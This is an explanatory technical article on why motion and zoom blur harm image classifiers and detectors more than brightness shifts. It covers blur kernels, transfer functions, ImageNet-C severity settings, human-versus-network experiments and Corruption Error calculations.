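# Why motion blur and zoom blur harm image recognition more than brightness shifts

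## How motion blur, zoom blur and brightness shifts change an image

Image recognition means getting a computer to name what a picture shows. Most systems that do this are neural networks, programs that engineers fit to large collections of labelled photographs. Cameras in cars, phones and robots often produce worse pictures than those in the collections, because the camera shook, the lens lost focus or the light changed. Researchers define a corruption as a change to an image that leaves its correct label the same, such as blurring a photo of a dog.

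A network that can handle an unusually bright picture often fails on one blurred by a moving or zooming camera. Experimenters have found this gap in classifiers, object detectors and models that answer questions about images, and they have proposed several explanations. One is that blur removes fine detail and displaces the outlines of objects. Another is that networks may become tolerant of brightness changes because of their filters and training. The test settings for blur may also be harsher than those for brightness. To judge these explanations, we need to know what blur and brightness shifts do to the pixels, and how the tests count mistakes.

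### What classifiers and detectors output

An image classifier scores every label on a fixed list and picks the one with the highest score. Its top-1 error is the share of test images for which that pick is wrong. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1000 labels. On the unaltered photographs, the classifier ResNet-50 had a top-1 error of 23.9%, and the older AlexNet had 43.5%. Guessing at random among 1000 equally common labels would give 99.9%.

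Object detection is harder because the model must also find the objects. A detector outputs a list of rectangular boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Evaluators compare each box with those drawn by human annotators, and measure the overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box counts as correct if its label is right and its overlap reaches a threshold, often 0.5. If a detector places a 100-pixel square box 20 pixels too far to the right, the shared part is 80 pixels wide and the two boxes together span 120, so the overlap is 0.67.

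These matches determine precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of annotated objects that the detector found. Accepting boxes of lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one kind of object by averaging precision over all levels of recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these values over all kinds of object. A stricter version also averages over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the box that was 20 pixels off would pass four of them.

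A detector's mAP depends heavily on the choice of threshold. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (Sayed and Brostow, 2020) started from a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, which scored 58.5 mAP at the 0.5 threshold and 37.0 on the stricter average. Both scores use the same images and boxes, so the 21.5-point difference comes from boxes that are roughly in the right place but don't fit the object tightly enough. A corruption that moves or widens an object's outline can therefore lower mAP even when the detector names the object correctly.

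### Motion blur

A camera sensor collects light for as long as the shutter is open. *Generating the Past, Present and Future from a Motion-Blurred Image* (2025) writes the result as

I = g( ∫ E(t) dt ),

where E(t) is the light falling on the sensor at time t, the integral runs over the exposure, and g is the camera response function, which turns the collected light into a stored pixel intensity. If nothing moves, E stays constant and the picture is sharp. If the camera moves, each pixel collects light from a succession of points in the scene. The traces get longer with faster movement and with longer exposure, and *Image as an IMU* (2025) notes that photographers lengthen the exposure in dim light. Averaging video frames gives much the same effect. For the training pictures of *SloMoDeblur* (2025), the researchers averaged 30 consecutive frames of video shot at 240 frames per second, which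 imitates an exposure of one eighth of a second.

For steady motion in a straight line, the length of the smear is speed times exposure time, L = vt. If a scene moves across the sensor at 120 pixels per second during an exposure of one eighth of a second, the smear is 15 pixels long. Each pixel in the blurred image is the unweighted average of 15 pixels in the sharp image that lie in a row along the direction of motion. A single bright pixel on a black background becomes a line 15 pixels long with one fifteenth of the original brightness, and a sharp edge perpendicular to the motion becomes a brightness ramp 15 pixels wide.

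The blur kernel is a small grid of weights that describes this averaging by showing how each pixel spreads over its neighbours. Applying the same grid at every position of an image is called convolution. (Books on optics call the kernel a point spread function.) For steady motion in a straight line, *Estimation of Motion Parameters for Ultrasound Images Using Motion Blur Invariants* (2020) gives a kernel with weight 1/L along a line of length L and zero everywhere else. The weights sum to one, so the overall brightness of the image doesn't change.

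Real hands do not move steadily. *Decoding Motion-Blurred QR Codes* (2026) gives the general rule that the kernel's weight at each displacement is the fraction of the exposure the image spent there, whatever order it moved in. A camera that vibrates back and forth spends more time near its turning points than in the middle of its swing, so its kernel is heaviest at the two ends. Sayed and Brostow simulated unsteady paths. They started with a random velocity and changed it at every step with a random acceleration, a pull back toward the starting position and an occasional jerk. They used three levels of shakiness, from very shaky to a nearly straight sweep, and cut each path short at one of five points to imitate shorter exposures. The motion blur in ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's classifier benchmark, follows only straight lines.

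Stripes make it possible to work out which details survive. Any image is a sum of smooth stripe patterns of different widths and directions. The spatial frequency f of a pattern is the number of light-dark cycles per pixel, so stripes that take 60 pixels to go from light to dark and back have f = 1/60. Averaging such a pattern over a window of length L returns the same pattern with a smaller swing:

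(1/L) ∫ cos(2πf(x + u)) du = H(f) · cos(2πfx), with H(f) = sin(πfL)/(πfL),

where u runs from −L/2 to L/2. H is the transfer function of the blur, the factor by which the contrast of each stripe pattern shrinks.

For L = 15 and stripes with a 60-pixel cycle, πfL is π/4, or 0.785. Its sine is 0.707, so the ratio H is 0.90 and the stripes keep about 90% of their contrast. Stripes with a 30-pixel cycle keep 64%. At a 15-pixel cycle, every 15-pixel window is half light and half dark, so all the averages are equal and the stripes vanish. Some finer stripes reappear with reduced contrast. At a 10-pixel cycle, H is −0.21, so about a fifth of the contrast remains, but light and dark are swapped.

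These figures treat the image as continuous. *Multiscale Super Resolution without Image Priors* (2026) gives the formula for discrete pixels, which is sin(πfL)/(L sin(πf)) in the notation used here. For L = 15, it changes the first two results only in the third decimal place and equals zero at 1/15, 2/15, 3/15 cycles per pixel and so on. The blur completely removes stripes at these frequencies, so sharpening cannot restore them. Stripes at nearby frequencies become so faint that trying to restore them mostly amplifies noise.

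Photographic engineers measure the same effect on real equipment as the modulation transfer function, which is the absolute value of H. A striped test chart in *Automatic Estimation of Modulation Transfer Functions* (2018) shows the usual pattern, in which blur fades fine stripes before coarse ones. With motion blur, the loss also depends on direction. The formula above applies to stripes perpendicular to the motion. Stripes parallel to the motion keep their full contrast because the blur only averages pixels within the same stripe. At 45 degrees, stripes with a 15-pixel cycle keep about 36% of their contrast.

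A single kernel also simplifies real blur in other ways. *Decoding Motion-Blurred QR Codes* assumes that no object covers another during the exposure, that the lighting stays constant and that the sensor does not saturate. A single kernel also requires the smear to be the same length everywhere, but *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) points out that in a real scene the length depends on the distance to the camera.

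Simulated blur also differs from camera blur in the order of operations. A camera adds up light and then applies the response function g, while benchmark code averages the stored intensities. If a pixel receives full white for half the exposure and black for the other half, a camera with a typical response curve, which raises the light to the power 1/2.2, would record 0.73. Averaging the stored values gives 0.5. Simulated blur therefore makes the trails of lamps and reflections duller than they would be in a photograph.

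### Zoom blur

Zoom blur occurs when the magnification changes while the shutter is open. Hendrycks and Dietterich give the example of a camera moving rapidly toward an object. *Blur2seq* (2025) describes camera blur in general as an average of warped copies of the sharp picture, one for each instant of the exposure. In zoom blur, each warp enlarges the picture about its centre.

Consider a point at distance r from the centre. In a copy with magnification z it lands at distance rz, so a zoom from 1 to z drags it outward over

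rz − r = r(z − 1) pixels.

At z = 1.3, a point 80 pixels from the centre leaves a smear 24 pixels long, and a point 10 pixels from it leaves a smear of 3. The centre does not move. Treating the smear as uniform over a small patch gives a rough estimate of how much contrast is lost. Ripples that run outward from the centre with a 30-pixel cycle would keep about 98% of their contrast where the smear is 3 pixels long and 23% where it is 24. Lines that point toward the centre, like the spokes of a wheel, stay sharp along their whole length.

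No single blur kernel can describe zoom blur, because convolution applies the same grid of weights at every position, while the length and direction of the smear change across the image. The smear runs horizontally to the right of the centre and vertically above it. *Shift Variant Image Degradation and Restoration Using Singular Value Decomposition* (2026) handles such blurs by making the blur length a function of position, L(x), which for zoom blur is r(z − 1). Since log(rz) = log r + log z, replacing distance with its logarithm turns magnification into a constant shift. In those coordinates zoom blur is an ordinary convolution, an instance of the broader class that *Decoding Motion-Blurred QR Codes* treats. The transfer function derived above for straight-line motion still does not apply to the whole image in its original pixels.

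The benchmark's more literal method crops the middle of the picture, enlarges the crop to full size, repeats this for a series of magnifications and averages the results with the original. The strongest setting uses 11 copies, magnified from 1.00 to 1.30 times in steps of 0.03, plus the original once more. The unmagnified picture therefore makes up two twelfths of the blend, and a faint sharp version stays visible under the blur. Because no copy is smaller than the original, objects also shift outward by an average of about 14% of their distance from the centre, or 11 pixels for a point 80 pixels out. In the most enlarged copy, the outer 41% of the picture's area falls outside the frame.

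### Brightness shifts

A camera's aperture, exposure time and ISO (sensitivity) control how bright a photograph is. According to *DiffPhysCam* (2025), a longer exposure adds motion blur, a higher ISO adds noise, and a wider aperture makes the zone of sharp focus shallower. Brightness also varies with the light itself, and Hendrycks and Dietterich name daylight as the source of the brightness changes they simulate. Their simulation changes only brightness, which a photographer can hardly do in fixed light.

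To brighten an image, the code converts each pixel from red, green and blue to HSV, which describes a colour by its hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, saturation is how far the colour is from grey, and value is the largest of the three colour intensities, from 0 to 1. The code adds a constant between 0.1 and 0.5 to the value, leaves hue and saturation unchanged, and converts back. For example, a brown pixel with intensities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 has value 0.4. Adding 0.3 to the value multiplies all three intensities by 1.75, to 0.7, 0.35 and 0.175.

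In a grey picture, a brightness shift adds the same number to every pixel. The strongest shift changes stripes that alternate between 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.9. The step between them is still 0.2, and the edges stay where they were. Relative contrast, the difference divided by the sum, falls from one third to one eighth, but it falls equally for broad and narrow stripes. Blur keeps the average brightness but removes contrast selectively, starting with the finer patterns.

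That account does not hold at the top of the scale. Value cannot exceed 1, so the code clips any larger result to 1. Grey lettering of value 0.6 on paper of value 0.9 is still visible after a shift of 0.3, at 0.9 against 1. After a shift of 0.4, both are 1 and the lettering disappears. The strongest setting turns every grey tone from 0.5 upward white. Two coloured pixels can still differ in hue or saturation after clipping, but detail in pale, colourless regions is lost as completely as stripes at a zero of the transfer function. The damage from a brightness shift therefore depends on how bright the original image was.

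The simulation also imitates stronger daylight poorly. Stronger light multiplies the light from every surface by the same factor, so a truly black surface stays black. The simulation instead adds a constant, which turns black into mid-grey and looks more like a thin haze over the picture. The code can also only brighten an image, not darken it.

### The five severity settings

ImageNet-C has five severity levels for each corruption. The values below come from the software package YAMLE, whose code is adapted from the original, and apply to images at least 65 pixels wide.

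| Severity | Motion blur: radius and sigma, in pixels | Zoom blur: largest magnification, approximate | Brightness: amount added to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 3 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 15 and 5 | 1.15 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 15 and 8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 15 and 12 | 1.24 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 20 and 15 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The pixel figures are easier to interpret relative to the size of the image. The functions in *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a downloadable version of the code on PyPI, take images of 224 by 224 pixels. The YAMLE code has milder settings for smaller images, and adds at most 0.3 to the brightness value of a 32-pixel image.

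The weights of the motion-blur kernel follow a Gaussian, or bell curve, along a line at a random angle, whereas the worked example used a uniform line. Of the two motion-blur numbers, sigma sets the width of the bell, and the radius is the distance at which the code cuts it off. The two shapes can be compared by standard deviation, the typical distance of the weight from its centre. A uniform smear of 15 pixels has a standard deviation of 4.3, which puts the worked example between severity 1 and severity 2. At severity 5 the cut-off bell is so flat that it spreads light about as widely as a uniform smear of 35 pixels, roughly a sixth of the picture's width. Stripes perpendicular to the motion then keep about half their contrast if they repeat every 60 pixels, and almost none if they repeat every 30.

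Motion blur is also the effect that the adaptation changes most. The programmers replaced Wand, the image-processing library behind the original effect, with their own code, which spreads each pixel equally in both directions. Wand's *Image Effects* describes its motion blur as a Gaussian blur along a line, but Wand relies on ImageMagick, which blurs to one side only. ImageMagick's *Bluring and Sharpening Images* calls the effect "a linearly fading blur in one direction only", and the source code, of which Android keeps a copy, builds only half of the bell curve, starting at its peak. This one-sided blur smears an object and also shifts its centre along the line of motion, by several pixels at the stronger settings. The shift doesn't change the label of a classified photograph, but an annotator's box around the sharp object no longer fits the blurred one.

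## Networks and people tested on the same blurred images

Blur can make a network fail in two ways. It may destroy the information that tells one object from another, so that no recogniser could do better. Or it may remove only the features that the network learned to rely on, while leaving others that would have been enough. Better training can reduce only the second kind of failure, which comes from the network rather than the image.

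Experimenters can show the same blurred image to a person or a retrained network to test whether blur removed the information needed to recognise the object or the original network failed to use it. If either names the object, the information was still there. Failure is weaker evidence that the information was lost, because every recogniser tried so far may share the same weakness.

### The first tests, in 2016

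In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) degraded 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten for each label, with blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression. They tested GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-CNN-S and a copy of AlexNet, all trained on undegraded ImageNet photographs. The networks range in size from 7 million parameters in GoogLeNet to 138 million in VGG-16.

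The blur kernel was a Gaussian with a standard deviation σ of 1 to 9 pixels. Its transfer function, exp(−2π²σ²f²), is the same in every direction. At σ = 2, stripes with a 30-pixel cycle keep 92% of their contrast, those with a 10-pixel cycle 45%, and those with a 5-pixel cycle 4%. This level of blur was enough to make VGG-16 label a Persian cat as a toy poodle. All four networks lost much of their accuracy at moderate blur. Noise with a standard deviation of 90 also reduced average accuracy to below 20%, although people could still recognise the pictures easily.

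The closest Dodge and Karam came to testing a brightness change was reducing contrast, which they did by blending each picture with plain grey in steps of a tenth. An equal blend halves every difference between pixels, in both broad shading and fine texture, so it weakens the 30-pixel stripes far more than a blur of σ = 2 does. Reduced contrast nevertheless harmed the networks' recognition much less than blur did. Weakening the whole picture evenly apparently matters less than removing its fine detail, and Dodge and Karam suggested that the networks relied on textures that blur removes. The comparison is rough because steps of blur and steps of contrast have no common unit. Contrast is also an imperfect substitute for brightness, since a brightness shift mostly preserves the differences between pixels.

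In VGG-16, blur only slightly changed the responses of the first layer of filters, but the differences grew through the network. By the last layer of filters, the responses were very different from those to the sharp picture.

Later that year, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, tested blurs closer to those cameras produce. They used uniform discs for an out-of-focus lens, straight horizontal or vertical lines for steady motion, and 100 random curved paths for camera shake, each within a 17-by-17-pixel grid. They resized each ImageNet test photograph so that its shorter side was 384 pixels, blurred it, and resized it again for VGG-16. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label was among the network's five highest-ranked labels.

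With the shorter side at 256 pixels, VGG-16 scored 90.9% on sharp pictures. Defocus discs with a radius of 4 pixels lowered the score to 81.5%, and discs with a radius of 8 lowered it to 61.0%. Camera shake lowered it to 69.0%. A horizontal smear of 8 pixels lowered it only to 83.3%, but the second resizing had shortened the smear to 5.3 pixels, about half the spread of the mildest motion blur in ImageNet-C. The more modern ResNet also fell from 92.9% to 66.1% at the largest defocus, so the weakness was not limited to VGG-16.

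Input size strongly affected accuracy on blurred pictures. When Vasiljevic and colleagues enlarged the same pictures to 512 pixels, accuracy on sharp ones hardly changed, at 90.8%, but accuracy at the largest defocus fell from 61.0% to 22.5%. Lost information can't explain that drop, because enlarging a picture removes nothing from it. Enlarging does stretch each soft edge over more pixels, which makes the edge less like those the network trained on. Shrinking had the opposite effect on the strongest blur they tried, a Gaussian with σ = 8. Accuracy rose from 17.4% at 256 pixels to 30.2% at 128, even though shrinking discards detail and cut accuracy on sharp pictures to 76.1%.

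The network was less confident on blurred pictures. The entropy of its output, which is higher when a network spreads its confidence over more labels, averaged 1.2 for sharp pictures and 3.8 at the largest defocus. A phone app could prompt the user for another photograph when the entropy is high.

### What training on blurred images restored

Vasiljevic and colleagues then fine-tuned VGG-16 by training it further on the ImageNet training pictures, with some of them blurred. Three passes through the pictures were enough to change the results. The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent at the 256-pixel size. Each column after the second is a version of the network trained on a different mixture of pictures.

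| Test pictures | Original network | Sharp and defocus, radii 2 to 8 | Sharp and camera shake | Defocus, radius 8 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 16.1 |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.5 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 67.0 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0 | 87.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 88.8 | 60.5 |
| Horizontal smear, 8 pixels | 83.3 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 28.0 |

The largest defocus lowered the original network's accuracy by 30 percentage points, and training on a mixture of sharp and defocused pictures recovered 26 of them. Camera shake lowered accuracy by 22 points, and training on it recovered 20. In both cases, the training reduced accuracy on sharp pictures by about 0.3 points. Because the retrained network received the same blurred pixels as the original, lost information can account for at most about 4 of the 30 points lost to defocus, and the rest came from the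 original network's training. This estimate holds only for blur of this size and a lenient score, and a stricter test might show a larger loss.

The last column shows the network trained on only one blur, with no sharp pictures mixed in. It did slightly better than the others on that blur but failed on almost five out of six sharp photographs. A sharp picture contains all the information in its blurred version and more, so the failures again came from the mismatch between training and test images.

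Robustness to one kind of blur carried over only partly to others. Training on camera shake helped with defocus, raising accuracy at the largest radius from 61.0% to 82.4%. Training on defocus helped less with camera shake and slightly lowered accuracy on the horizontal smear, from 83.3% to 80.7%. Vasiljevic and colleagues attribute this to direction, because defocus fades fine stripes whichever way they run, while a straight smear spares those along its path. Their shake paths were irregular and varied in direction, which is probably why training on them prepared the network for both defocus and straight smears.

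Deblurring the pictures first is an alternative to retraining. On a subset of the test pictures, the original network scored 61.6% at the largest defocus and 87.0% after a program deblurred them, almost exactly what the retrained network scored without deblurring. This is further evidence that the information had survived the blur. But the program was given the exact blur kernel, which a camera would have to estimate, and the simulated blur did not include the sensor noise that makes real pictures hard to restore. Deblurring also took about four minutes per picture.

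Training recovered less of the lost accuracy in semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel with the object it belongs to. Vasiljevic and colleagues measured how well the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones, and the largest defocus reduced this score from 70.0% to 23.1%. Fine-tuning raised it to 43.0%, recovering 20 of the 47 lost points, but lowered the score on sharp pictures by 1.8 points. Within four pixels of an object's boundary, the score was 55.5% on sharp pictures, 13.2% on blurred ones and 30.5% after fine-tuning. Blur mixes the colours of an object and its background along the outline, which leaves less information there for any network to recover, although a network can often name an object without locating its exact edges.

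Training from the start on a wider range of blur seems to transfer better to other kinds of blur. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight kinds of network on equal shares of sharp pictures and pictures with Gaussian blur of σ = 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels. These networks did much better than ordinary ones on ImageNet-C's motion and zoom blur, which they hadn't trained on, and on several kinds of noise. They did no better on its brightness shifts or loss of contrast. Their gain on motion blur contrasts with the setback on the horizontal smear in the 2016 experiment. The results may differ because that smear was so mild that the original network had little accuracy to regain, or because the 2016 training covered a narrower range of blur.

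Jang and Tong also found a likely mechanism. They showed the networks striped patterns and recorded which stripe width produced the strongest response in each filter. Filters in ordinary networks responded most to fine stripes, while those in blur-trained networks responded most to coarser ones. Training almost entirely on sharp photographs does little to maintain a network's use of coarse features when fine ones give the answer sooner.

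The order of training matters too. Because newborn babies see poorly and their sight sharpens over time, several groups have trained networks on blurred pictures first and sharp ones later. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, for example, describes a 2025 schedule of 13 passes with blur at σ = 2, 27 at σ = 1 and 160 on sharp pictures. Such networks may not stay tolerant of blur, however. Jang and Tong report that in their earlier experiments, networks trained in this order quickly lost the ability to recognise blurred objects once training moved to sharp pictures.

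### People and networks compared

Testing people is another way to check whether blurred images retain the information needed to recognize them. For *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), Dodge and Karam recruited 15 paid workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds. Some photographs were sharp, while others had Gaussian blur (σ = 2 to 10 pixels) or noise. Participants had no time limit and could look at labelled examples while deciding. They scored 92.9% on sharp photographs. On blurred ones, they were more accurate than VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a version of Google's Inception network, even after the researchers had fine-tuned the networks on blurred images.

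That last result may not contradict the recovery in the 2016 experiment, because the fine-tuning was much weaker. It used 250 photographs, while the ImageNet training set has 1.2 million. The procedure also favoured people at the milder settings. Dodge and Karam began with the strongest blur and reduced it until the answer was right, then counted every milder version as correct. Someone guessing afresh at each of the five levels, with a one-in-ten chance each time, would appear to score 41% at the mildest, since 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. A network that repeats the same wrong breed gains nothing from the extra attempts, and the networks without fine-tuning put most of the heavily degraded pictures into one or two breeds. The comparison at σ = 10 avoids this problem because it uses a single attempt.

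People also had difficulty with blur. Their accuracy fell faster with blur than with noise, whereas the networks' accuracy fell faster with noise. People and networks also made largely different mistakes.

With unlimited time, people can study a picture piece by piece. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) describes a second experiment in which each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, too briefly for an eye movement. Eight people chose among eight animal categories and scored 99.3% on sharp pictures. Fine-tuned networks now came close to human accuracy at most levels of blur and fell behind only at the strongest. The categories were deliberately easy, and Dodge and Karam note that colour alone may have been enough to identify some animals. Colour would help a network as much as a person, since blur largely preserves broad areas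 of it.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, ran larger tests in a laboratory, where they could control the screen and the viewing distance. Observers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair. The researchers added up each network's scores for all the ImageNet labels within a category, so a network did not have to tell one breed of dog from another. People did much better than three networks trained on ordinary photographs when the pictures were blurred, but only slightly better when the contrast was low. The difference between blur and contrast found in 2016 therefore partly reflects how networks differ from people.

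Geirhos and colleagues then trained a separate network on each distortion, and each clearly beat the human observers on the distortion it was trained on, including blur. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on pictures with evenly distributed grey noise. Training on eight distortions at once still gave only 11 to 14% accuracy on a noise type left out of training, compared with 6% for guessing. People coped with most of the distortions without having practised on them.

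Experimenters have since compared people with networks that trained on blur in different ways. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, collected 6,817 answers from 170 people, using the same 16 categories and blurs of σ = 4, 8 and 16 on pictures 224 pixels wide. They gave the same pictures to AlexNet, trained in four ways:

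- On sharp pictures alone, its accuracy dropped steeply under strong blur.
- On pictures blurred at σ = 4 alone, it did well only near that level.
- On pictures that went from blurred to sharp during training, it was barely more tolerant of blur than after sharp pictures alone.
- On an even mixture of sharp pictures and pictures blurred at σ = 4, it coped with a wide range of blur about as well as people did.

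AlexNet dates from 2012 and is small by later standards. If changing its training pictures lets it match people on blur, the ordinary version's failure can't be due to its design. However, the blur-trained version still didn't recognize objects the way people do. Yoshihara and colleagues covered alternate squares of a picture with grey, which hides local detail but preserves the object's overall shape. People lose little accuracy on such pictures, and the blur-trained AlexNet did no better on them than the ordinary one.

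The largest comparison, by Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, included 7,718 participants and 14 corruptions. To put people and networks on a common scale, they used a formula that estimates how much of a picture's visible information a viewer could still extract. They then averaged accuracy from an untouched picture to one with no visible information left. None of their 21 networks matched people throughout, and the remaining gap was widest for blur.

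In the tests by Shen and colleagues, ResNet-50 averaged 0.53 with median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and 0.47 with glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. Human averages, calculated from the network's reported scores relative to people, were about 0.84 and 0.82. Brief retraining on some 12,000 pictures raised the network's averages to 0.69 and 0.65, closing about half the gap. The recovery was smaller than in 2016, but the test range was much wider and the retraining much shorter.

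By 2026 the best networks had overtaken people on degraded pictures overall. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested a version of OpenCLIP, a network that learned from about two billion web pictures and their captions. Its accuracy averaged 78% over 17 tests that included blur, noise, sketches and silhouettes, while people averaged 72%. This average doesn't show whether the network was ahead on blur alone. When the researchers blurred all the pictures for the network at σ = 2.5, its accuracy fell only to 72%. Its mistakes also became more like people's, with agreement beyond chance rising from 0.28 to 0.37. Agreement between one person and another was 0.43.

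Wolff and colleagues attribute the closer match to human eyesight. The optics of the eye and the first stages of visual processing already weaken fine detail, especially in a brief glimpse. A Gaussian blur of about 2.5 pixels roughly reproduces this loss under the viewing conditions of their tests. If they are right, mild blur mostly removes detail that people hardly use at a glance but ordinary networks depend on.

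### The blur at which people fail

Jang and Tong judge from earlier experiments that a blur of σ = 8 on a picture 224 pixels wide impairs human recognition but doesn't abolish it. A formula in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) converts blur into visual acuity for a picture assumed to span 15 degrees of the field of view. By that formula, σ = 8 corresponds to vision of about 20/540, which means seeing from 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees from 540.

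The human curves of Shen and colleagues decline slowly at first, then drop faster beyond a turning point. An average of 0.84 implies this drop comes late. Suppose people scored 95% up to some point on the scale and could only guess among the 16 categories beyond it. That point would be 88% of the way along the scale for an average of 0.84, and 53% of the way for ResNet-50's average of 0.53. Real curves fall more gradually, so these positions are only illustrative.

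Strong enough blur removes fine detail from an image completely. Image files normally store brightness in 256 steps, and stripes disappear once their contrast shrinks to less than one step. At σ = 8, even pure black and white stripes disappear if more than about 15 cycles fit across a 224-pixel picture. At σ = 16, the strongest blur that Yoshihara and colleagues showed to people, the limit is about seven cycles. Finer patterns, such as the spots on a dalmatian or the keys of a keyboard, are then missing from the file, and neither a person nor a retrained network can recover them.

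## ImageNet-C: fifteen corruptions on one classifier benchmark

The 2016 tests covered blur but not brightness shifts, and each research group chose its own pictures, blurs and scores. A fair comparison needs one network that labels the same photographs under both kinds of change. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C in 2019 to allow comparisons across many corruptions, and researchers were still publishing results on it in 2026.

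### What the benchmark contains

ImageNet-C starts from the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, which networks do not see during training. Code applies 15 corruptions to each photograph at five severities, which makes 3.75 million test pictures, as *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) works out. The corruptions fall into four groups:

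- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in poor light; shot noise, which arises because light arrives in discrete particles; and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

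The code varies a corruption from image to image where possible, so no two images get the same fog. It saves every result as a lightly compressed JPEG, which adds slight compression damage even to the brightened images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on the 15 corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. Researchers may still use cropping, mirroring and other kinds of distortion. The rule matters a great deal for blur because, in 2016, three training passes through partly blurred pictures restored most of VGG-16's accuracy. To tune a network before the test, researchers can use four spare corruptions, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered colour saturation. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs.

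### Corruption Error and what it hides

Some corruptions are harder than others at the same severity number. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted each of the 15 to count about equally in the final score, so they divided every network's error by AlexNet's. Let E(s,c) be a network's top-1 error on corruption c at severity s, and let A(s,c) be AlexNet's error on the same pictures. The Corruption Error, in percent, is

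CE(c) = 100 · [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)].

The mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CEs. AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption by definition, and lower is better.

A low CE can simply mean that a network is good at recognising photographs in general. Relative CE therefore subtracts the error on clean photographs and compares only the damage:

Relative CE(c) = 100 · Σ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] / Σ [A(s,c) − A(clean)],

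where both sums run over the five severities.

ResNet-50 has a CE of 78 for motion blur, 80 for zoom blur and 57 for brightness. The blur CEs are about 40% higher than the brightness CE, but this understates the gap in error, because each CE is a percentage of AlexNet's error on the same corruption and AlexNet also had far more trouble with blur. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet's error was 78.6% for motion blur, 79.8% for zoom blur and 56.5% for brightness. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists the same errors to more decimal places, with 56.4592% for brightness.

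Multiplying each CE by AlexNet's error gives ResNet-50's own average error:

- motion blur: 0.78 × 78.6 = 61.3%
- zoom blur: 0.80 × 79.8 = 63.8%
- brightness: 0.57 × 56.5 = 32.2%

The published CEs are whole numbers, so these results may be off by up to 0.4 points. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues list ResNet-50's errors directly, as 61% on motion blur and 64% on zoom blur.

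ResNet-50 thus makes about twice as many mistakes on blurred pictures as on brightened ones. The difference is larger when measured as the increase over its 23.9% error on clean pictures. Motion blur adds 37 percentage points, zoom blur 40 and brightness only 8.

CE removes whatever part of the gap AlexNet shares with the network being tested. That is reasonable for ranking networks, as Hendrycks and Dietterich intended, but it makes CE a poor guide to which corruptions do the most harm. They say any baseline would work, even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, CE would equal the raw error and show the full gap.

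Error rates and CEs are easy to confuse. A table of blur errors in *The Many Faces of Robustness* lists error rates of 67, 81, 66 and 74% for the larger network ResNet-152 on defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur, but these numbers are identical to its CEs in another table of the same paper. They average 72, yet the mean column lists 58, which is the average after converting the CEs to error rates. ResNet-152's real error on motion blur is about 52%, nine points lower than ResNet-50's, but the printed row makes it look higher.

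### Where blur and brightness rank among the fifteen

The same conversion works for the other corruptions. The table lists them from most to least harmful for ResNet-50. All errors are averages over the five severities, and the blur errors in the last column are published values.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 77 |
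| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 73 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 71 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 68 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 64 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 61 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 61 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 85 | 55 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 47 |
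| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32 |

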